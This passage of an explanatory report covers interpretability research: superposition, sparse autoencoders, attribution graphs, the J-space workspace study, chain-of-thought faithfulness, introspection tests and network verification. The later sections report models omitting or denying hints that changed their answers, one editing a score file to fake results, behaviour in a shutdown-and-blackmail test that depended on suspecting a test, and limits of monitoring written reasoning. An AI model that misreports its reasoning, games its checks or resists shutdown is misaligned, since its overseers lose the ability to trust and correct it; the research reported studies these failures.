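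If the picture contains a cat and a car, the arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87). The later layer then reads 0.5 for the cat, 0.5 for the car and −1 for the clock, so it detects the correct two features but at half their strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a picture that contains none of them.

The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. Suppose that each feature is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others. Among pictures that contain at least one of them, only about 1% contain two or more, so the network seldom makes a mistake. If each feature were present in half of all pictures, that proportion would be 57%, and the network would do better if it ignored one feature and represented the other two properly. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic observed this trade-off in *Toy Models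 of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks on data with more features than the networks had dimensions. The networks stored more features than dimensions only if the features were rare, and sometimes arranged them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

The example also shows why it is hard to read a layer one unit at a time. The second unit gives 0 for a cat, but also for an empty picture and for a car and a clock together. The first unit gives −0.5 for both a car and a clock. The two units represent "cat", "car" and "clock" only in combination. Real layers have thousands of units, and the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows very quickly with the number of units, so a layer has room for an enormous number of features. Smolensky's claim that each unit takes part in many patterns describes such a layer well.

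### Finding the arrows

The example started with known arrows, but an engineer looking at a trained network has only the activations and must work out which arrows produced them. One tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations.

Researchers run the model on a great deal of text and record its activations at one layer. For each activation, the autoencoder computes the strength of every feature in a long list, usually much longer than the number of units in the layer. Each strength is a weighted sum of the activation's values, with negative results set to zero. The autoencoder then approximates the original activation by multiplying each feature's vector by its strength and adding the results. The weights and vectors start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the sum of the approximation error and a penalty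 on the total strength of the features.

The penalty is necessary because there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. The activation (1, 0) could come from a cat at strength 1, or from a cat at strength 2, a car at strength 1 and a clock at strength 1, since those arrows also add up to (1, 0). If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength, it totals 0.1 for the first explanation and 0.4 for the second. Training therefore favours explanations that use few features, on the assumption that only a few of the many features a network can represent are relevant at any one moment.

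The penalty also introduces a small error. Setting the cat's strength to 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05² for the inaccuracy plus 0.095 for the penalty, or 0.0975 in total, which is slightly lower than the loss for the correct answer. Researchers have since designed versions that reduce this error.

The autoencoder only numbers the features. To name one, a researcher looks at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common, though often a language model makes the guess. The researcher can then test the label by checking whether it predicts where else the feature becomes active, and by changing the feature's strength while the model being studied runs.

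In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a very small language model with 512 units in its middle layer and found thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and for DNA sequences. Human judges found most of the features far easier to understand than the units. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

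### From features to circuits

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know which features were active and how they influenced one another. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for diagramming both for a single prompt. The diagram is called an *attribution graph*.

The researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate a step of the model's processing, so that readable features can replace the units that normally carry out that step. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, they used 30 million features.

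They then run the model on a prompt and note which features become active. The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so they add whatever it missed as "error" terms, which make the total match the real model exactly but have no interpretation. They also hold the pattern of attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point. With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them.

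Suppose one feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a later feature, so it contributes 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.15 and the error terms contribute 0.15, the later feature receives 1.5 in total, 80% of it from the first feature. Repeating this calculation for every active feature gives a graph with far too many lines to read, so a program removes the weakest lines and a researcher groups features that seem to have the same role.

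The graph is only a hypothesis, because the researchers made it from their imitation of the model. To test it, they suppress a group of features in the real model and see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a range of tasks, including the sum 36 + 59. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and nobody had told Haiku which procedure to use. It might have memorised the answer, or learned the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1 to the tens.

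To see what the arithmetic features did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's responses, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and one that responds to sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band. Some features appear as a regular grid of dots because they respond only when the first number ends in one particular digit and the second ends in another.

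The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which the model works through in parallel. On one path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for sums of roughly 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates a feature for sums that end in 5. This second path works like a table of single-digit sums. It gives the exact last digit but doesn't distinguish 15 from 95.

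The model then combines the paths. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it must be 95. The model gets the right answer without carrying a digit because the rough path already accounts for the size of the whole sum.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for "6 plus 9", the model's answers changed as the graph predicted. The feature was also active in texts that contained no written sum, such as a reference to a journal article where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. This is some evidence that the feature represents adding the digits rather than recognising a familiar exercise.

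The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but as far as the graph shows, the model did not use it. Most likely, it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one, but nothing about the paths inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like the people in Johansson and Hall's experiment who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen, the model gave a plausible explanation that did not match the cause.

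A programmer who relied on the model's answer would have described the system as using the school method of addition. The mistake would do no harm for this sum of two small numbers, since both methods give 95, but the methods fail in different ways. Someone who forgets to carry will be wrong by exactly 10, while a slight error in the rough path may only sometimes change the answer to a neighbouring number with the same last digit.

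### How much of the network do these methods explain?

The addition graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph covered only part of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention fixed, it also does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which in some tasks is the most important step.

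Researchers judge features partly by how well they rebuild the original activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features explained at least 65% of the variance, which is the average squared difference between the activations and their mean. Because the unexplained part may or may not matter, researchers also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it performs. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In a slightly different test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the relevant steps of a small language model with transcoder features and left out the error terms. The replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

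An autoencoder this simple must make some errors, however long it is trained. In the example with three arrows, the correct strength for the cat is 1 whether the cat appears alone, with a car or with a clock. But any weighted sum of the two units that gives 1 in all three cases also gives 1 for an empty picture, where the correct strength is 0.

The method also fails to find some features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them among their 34 million. The model must represent the others somehow. Features for rare facts are especially hard to find, because an autoencoder needs many examples of a feature to learn it.

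It is even less clear whether the features are the network's own. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same data from Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released in 2024, changing only the random starting values. In one set of runs, with 131,000 features each, only about 30% of the features were the same. In another 2025 study, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling gave these features scores similar to those of features from trained models. Part of what makes a feature look meaningful may therefore come from the text and the method. Stich's question about caloric applies here, and changing a feature and observing the effect is a better way to answer it than finding a convincing label.

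### Different circuits, same behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the one the network uses. For example, a network might output yes only when exactly one of two lamps is on. One circuit for this checks whether at least one lamp is on and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both circuits give the same answer in all four cases, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses.

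In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found that looking inside often failed to settle how they worked. Several different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and a single part could have several interpretations that passed the usual tests. In a large model, nobody can check every candidate, and a researcher who finds one good explanation will usually stop looking.

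In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113. Like a clock, it represented each number as an angle, and it added numbers by adding their angles. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with a slightly different design learned the same task by another method, which also used circles but did not add the angles. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models also did ordinary addition in a clock-like way.

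A clock with ten marks gives the same last digit as Haiku's table. For example, moving 9 steps forward from 6 leads to 5. The clock was found in other language models, not in Haiku, so both accounts may be correct. But the features in Haiku's graph came from a method that breaks the model's activity into separate items, each either absent or active. Such a method might well represent a clock as a set of separate positions, so the table of digit pairs might be an approximate description of a smoother process. The suppression experiments show that these features affect the answer, but not that a table is the best description of how they do so.

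### Is full reverse-engineering a realistic aim?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of neural networks' processing they will eventually be able to decode. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He compared the goal to a brain scan, which can reveal a tumour without explaining every nerve cell.

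A month earlier, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda had published discouraging results from a test of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful user requests than a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probe is simpler and takes less compute, though it finds only what somebody has already thought to look for. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders less priority.

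In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who led the paper *A Definition of AGI*, and Laura Hiscott argued that the search for a full mechanistic account of a neural network is misguided, because complex systems seldom reduce to a few simple mechanisms. If a model takes up a terabyte, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will probably leave out most of what the model does. They recommended studying large-scale patterns in a network's activations instead of individual units and circuits, as people study the weather without following every molecule.

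Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a person could understand a whole model at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could explain its parts. Engineers can find the faulty part of a modern operating system, even though nobody can keep the whole system in mind, because programmers divided it into parts with limited connections between them. Researchers do not yet know how far trained networks divide up in this way.

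By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they proposed starting with a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring success by whether the problem improves. Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought a detailed understanding of how networks work was more likely to hold up in new situations than techniques that happened to work in tests. He was encouraged by networks trained from the start to use very few connections.

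Smolensky's distinction helps here because the two sides partly want different things. If he was right, a complete and exact account of a language model in human concepts was never practical. Results since then fit that view, because researchers have such accounts only for tiny networks and for fragments of larger ones. An approximate account can still be useful if its users know where it stops working. Physicists can calculate the error in Newton's laws for an object of a given size and speed, but nobody can yet do the same for an attribution graph. The 2026 study that looks for something like conscious access in language models has a narrower aim, since it concentrates on a small set of a model's representations, which it calls the J-space.

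## Which of its own processes can a language model report?

The study that named the J-space started from a theory about people that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for seeing, speaking, moving and so on, which work in parallel and mostly have no access to each other's results. A little information at a time enters a shared *global workspace*, where every processor can read it. For example, someone who notices that the milk has gone off can say so, change her plan for breakfast and remember to buy more, because speech, planning and memory all receive this information.

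Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped turn this into a theory about brain circuits. In a 2026 commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they describe two signs of the workspace in people. One is *ignition*. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus just strong enough to notice, brain activity jumps and spreads widely. A slightly weaker stimulus sets off only a small wave of activity that soon dies away. The other sign is limited capacity, which is why people busy with one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk past.

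In 2017 Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider applied the theory to machines in an article in *Science*. They sorted mental processing into three kinds:

- *Unconscious computation* (C0) is everything the brain does without the workspace, such as recognising a face.
- *Global availability* (C1) means that the system can select a piece of information and use it for many purposes. A driver who sees the low-fuel light can mention it, look for a petrol station or cancel a detour.
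- *Self-monitoring* (C2) means that the system represents its own state, such as how sure it is or whether it has just made a mistake.

Global availability and self-monitoring can occur separately. A typist's fingers slow down after she hits a wrong key, even if a computer secretly corrects the word on the screen and she believes she typed it properly. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider concluded that the machines of 2017 mostly did unconscious computation. They also held that a machine with both global availability and self-monitoring would count as conscious, but anyone who distinguishes access from felt experience, as Block does, can reject that claim. Researchers can test whether a machine has global availability, because that is a question about its processing.

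### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on several versions of Claude and published it in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. People can usually put into words what they are conscious of, so the researchers looked for representations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it says it.

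Their method uses a *Jacobian*, a table that lists how fast each output of a calculation changes when someone changes each input slightly. Let *h* be the activation at some layer. The researchers compute the Jacobian from *h* to the activation at the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones, and average it over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ small change in *h*)

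The *Jacobian lens* then turns any activation at that layer into a ranking of words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(W × norm(J × *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for scoring tokens, and "softmax" is the formula that turned the scores for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" into probabilities. The lens replaces the remaining layers with a single multiplication.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the researchers measure how fast the score for "spider" rises as they increase each one. In three texts the rates for the first number are 3, 1 and 2, and the rates for the second are 4, −3 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0). The second number had an effect in every text, but the direction depended on the text, so averaging removes it. Let the vector for "ant" be (0.5, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, an activation of (2, 0) gives

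spider: (2 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 4
ant: (2 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = 1

and the lens lists "spider" first. The researchers can also use the vectors to edit the activation. This one consists of one unit of "spider" and none of "ant". Swapping the two amounts turns it into (0.5, 1), which scores 1 for "spider" and 1.25 for "ant". In a real model, with thousands of numbers in each activation, the swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged.

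An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's scoring table to a middle layer without using J. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the two methods on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". In the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then listed words such as "legs" and "claws" in later layers.

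The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The same units also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of words are mostly noise, and in the last few they mainly show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list included "ERROR".

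### Does the model use these words?

A list of plausible words could be a by-product of processing that happens elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby.

They then compared the J-space with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. This smaller effect disappeared when the researchers held the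 relevant J-space values fixed, which suggests that the remainder had influenced the report through the J-space.

The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects vectors by their effect on the model's words. The tests of silent reasoning are more convincing. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without writing "spider". When the researchers replaced the model's internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on 50 such questions.

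Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "spider" worked only because it contained a trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

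If the J-space works like a workspace, one edit to it should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps gave the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed mostly where the original word was weak in the J-space, as number words often were. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not find.

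The model can also put a word there on request. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens but not in the copied text. Topics they told it to ignore appeared less often than topics they told it to think about, but more often than topics they did not mention. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear have difficulty avoiding the thought.

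### Fluent Spanish and the length of a line

Most of the model's work does not require the J-space. In the clearest demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish that did not name the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. The model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of question almost every time and hardly affected the other two tasks.

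"Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four tasks, even though only two depended on it. In another experiment, the relevant information did not appear until someone asked for it. The researchers used text with a line break after roughly the same number of characters each time, so a model continuing it has to track the current line's length. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties in the J-space did not move the break.

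When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space. The model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered F, or S after the swap, without ever writing the number. The model had some record of the length in every case, but the record entered the J-space only when the model had to report the length or do something new with it.

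This is close to what "unconscious" means for people in the four-step argument, but engineers can examine the model's record. In 2025, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers worked out much of how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeps this count. Its activations move along a curve as the line gets longer, and other parts of the network compare that position with the usual length of a line.

The broadest test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. It spared the vectors for words the model was about to say, to interfere with reasoning rather than speech. Even the heaviest removal barely affected five of fourteen tasks: answering multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable. On seven others, performance fell well below that of the smaller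 Claude Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, reasoning in several steps, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The removal did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

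Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. Yet across the fourteen tasks, performance fell on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions. Many people would also expect a fluent translator to work more automatically than someone sitting an exam. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their division matches human automaticity only in part, and suggest that a model's "automatic" tasks could be defined as those that do not need the J-space. But that would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. They cannot yet predict which tasks will be automatic. The Spanish passage is better evidence of two routes because the text and the fact stay the same, and only the use of the fact changes.

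### How much like a human workspace is it?

Dehaene and Naccache called the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They think the J-space meets the 2017 criterion of global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring. For example, "damn" sometimes appears in the lens after the model fails to suppress a forbidden topic.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked for further tests, including one for ignition. Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This sharp switch resembles ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache still want clearer evidence that contents compete for entry.

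Another test used a passage that mentions croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The researchers asked the model to name either the country or a different one. When they removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name the country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often. Psychologists use similar tasks with people because unconscious processing is bad at holding back an obvious answer.

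The capacity of the J-space is harder to compare with that of people. About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-space at any point, and one or two at any single layer.

Some differences between brains and language models remain. In the brain, loops of activity keep a thought going, but a language model passes information through its layers once for each token, and can prolong its deliberation only by writing text and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. It can also access any earlier word directly, so its sense of time, if it has one, would be unlike a person's.

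Anthropic had invited several outside specialists to comment, and published the replies of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The specialists included Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. These four distinguish three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that some representations can be reported and used flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what its contents affect. The strongest is that the stream is a full workspace, which connects separate specialised processors and broadcasts to all of them.

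Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong. They see only promising signs for the second, because the words used in arithmetic and those used in storytelling might each be accessible for unrelated reasons. The third lacks support because nobody has shown that Claude contains separate processors of the required kind. They are very uncertain whether Claude has felt experiences. The argument about AI depends only on the weakest claim, which is enough to separate what a model can report from what it cannot.

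### The same lens on other models

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens has faults. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as two words. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to three. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and nobody yet knows what causes a word to enter the J-space.

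Neel Nanda's contribution to the commentary includes an early independent test. Nanda and two junior researchers used only 25 short texts to build the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Changing the word the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction, and telling the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words succeeded, but tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes.

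On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. So in Qwen, swapping in "France" may work partly because its vector resembles the one for "Paris", a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy, but he was still convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He thought the lens was a simple but imperfect way to look at it, and expected it to be more reliable for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

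### What models write about their reasoning

The simplest way to find out what a model is doing is to read the steps it writes out before it answers, and developers hope to catch bad behaviour this way. The method works only if the text mentions what influenced the answer, a property that researchers call *faithfulness*. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used, which is a reason to doubt that what models write is faithful.

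Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief.

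In a second experiment, the team trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for giving that answer. The model learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave other reasons for its choice, but here the experimenters knew the actual cause.

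In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young gave similar hints to twelve newer open models, which mentioned them between about 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. When Young applied three methods for detecting a mention to the same reasoning, the overall rates were roughly 70%, 74% and 83%, so small differences between studies mean little. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models directly whether they had used anything unusual in the prompt. They often denied relying on a hint that had demonstrably changed their answer.

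These tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, so it need not mention the professor. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that harmful plans are often too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. They found that when a task was hard enough that the model had to write out its steps, it struggled to hide what it was doing from a monitor that read them. The results on mathematics problems in the J-space study are consistent with this, since the model relied on written steps most when the work was too much to do silently. But monitoring written reasoning becomes less effective as models learn to do more without writing. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn about its behaviour from its written reasoning,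 had declined.

The lens sometimes shows what the model leaves out of its text. In a safety test described by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it wrote the false numbers, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it wrote in 71% of them that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on its suspicion that the situation was staged. Nanda pointed out that removing those vectors may only have stopped the model from *writing* that the situation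 was fake, and what a model has written affects what it does next.

### Detecting a concept placed in the activations

A model's report about itself is hard to check when nobody knows what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, addressed this by inserting a concept he had chosen. He extracted the concept's activation pattern, added it to the model's activations while the model was reading, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial he used the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting.

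If a model starts writing about shouting and only then says that it detects an injected thought, it may have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted only cases where the model reported a thought before its text revealed the concept. Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, did this in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. Its reports were therefore unreliable, but guessing does not explain them, because it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

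In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread". When asked about it, the model usually apologised and called the word an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word. It sometimes made up a reason, like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. The model apparently used its earlier activations as well as the text to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

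The J-space study repeated the injection test with lens vectors, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. That rate is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, which claimed it had detected something, so the model only had to name the concept. They also identified the 1% of attention components that were best at copying J-space contents between tokens. Switching these off lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random components did not lower it. These components are therefore at least part of the mechanism that produces the reports.

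Other groups have found the ability in smaller models, but it was fragile. Ely Hahami and colleagues reported in late 2025 that Llama 3.1 8B also named the injected concept about 20% of the time, but did badly when they changed the wording or offered a choice of concepts. It was better at judging an injection's strength, with up to 70% accuracy on a four-point scale where guessing would give 25%.

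Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in 2026 that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. But the logit lens revealed clear signs in its middle layers that it had detected the injection, and these signs faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how a language model might introspect, the detection rate rose from under 1% to nearly 40%, with hardly any more false alarms. The model had therefore been able to report the injection even when it denied it.

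## Why is it hard to predict what such systems will do?

Engineers usually judge a program by comparing what it does with a *specification*, an exact statement of what it should do, but nobody has one for recognising a cat or understanding a sentence. A model is also a poor guide to its own future behaviour if it denies noticing an injected concept when its middle layers show clear signs of detecting it.

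### Sorting numbers and recognising cats

What a program that sorts a list of numbers must do can be specified in one sentence. The output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input, and no number may be smaller than the one before it. A mathematician can use this specification to prove that a short sorting program works for every possible list, including lists that nobody will ever try. She can also check any single answer without knowing how the program found it.

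An image-labelling program should output "cat" if and only if the picture shows a cat. This requirement is inexact, because the program receives only numbers and nobody can specify which arrangements of numbers show a cat. A specification that a computer could test would itself be a cat recogniser. Programmers could not turn their tacit knowledge of what cats look like into rules, so they also have no such rules for checking what a network has learned.

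Other learned systems do have specifications. A network that solves Rubik's Cube is opaque, but anyone can check its solution by turning the faces. A trained network is opaque because it learned, whatever its task, whereas the lack of a specification comes from the task. Here it does matter that people see and understand unconsciously, because they cannot tell an engineer what would count as a right answer in general. They can only judge one picture at a time. (Some deliberate tasks have the same problem, such as deciding whether someone acted "reasonably".)

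Developers test networks on examples that people have labelled. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of such pictures, has 10,000 for testing. Nearly all the others are meaningless static, but nobody can write down which ones are not.

### Proving that small changes make no difference

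Engineers can still prove that a network meets a partial specification. For pictures, the usual specification is that if the network labels a particular photograph "cat", it gives the same label to every version of that photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a set amount.

The three-input unit from the start of this report shows how such a proof works. Its weights were 2, −3 and 1, and its total for one set of inputs was 1.2. If each input can rise or fall by up to 0.1, the total can fall by at most

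0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6

so it stays at 0.6 or above. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But if each input can change by 0.25, the total can fall by 1.5, to −0.3. The unit replaces negative totals with zero, so it may now be either on or off, and the proof has to cover both cases. Two such units give up to four cases, and *n* units give up to 2ⁿ. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

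Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their method often avoids the worst case by waiting as long as possible to settle whether each unit is on or off, since many units turn out not to affect the answer. They tested it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Earlier specialised tools had managed only 10 or 20 units in a single hidden layer. Among other things, they proved that the networks always output "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

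That guarantee is much more useful than any guarantee about small changes to a photograph. Engineers could state it because the inputs to these networks are quantities such as speed and direction, so they could write "far away" as a range of numbers, which they couldn't do with pixel values.

Researchers now hold a yearly competition for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are some of its results:

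| Network | Approximate number of weights | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

How hard a network is to analyse depends on more than its number of weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are harder to analyse because their layers do more complicated calculations. They were also poor classifiers, with about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another program reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers penalised it for wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer problems are a poor test of whether a reported proof is sound.

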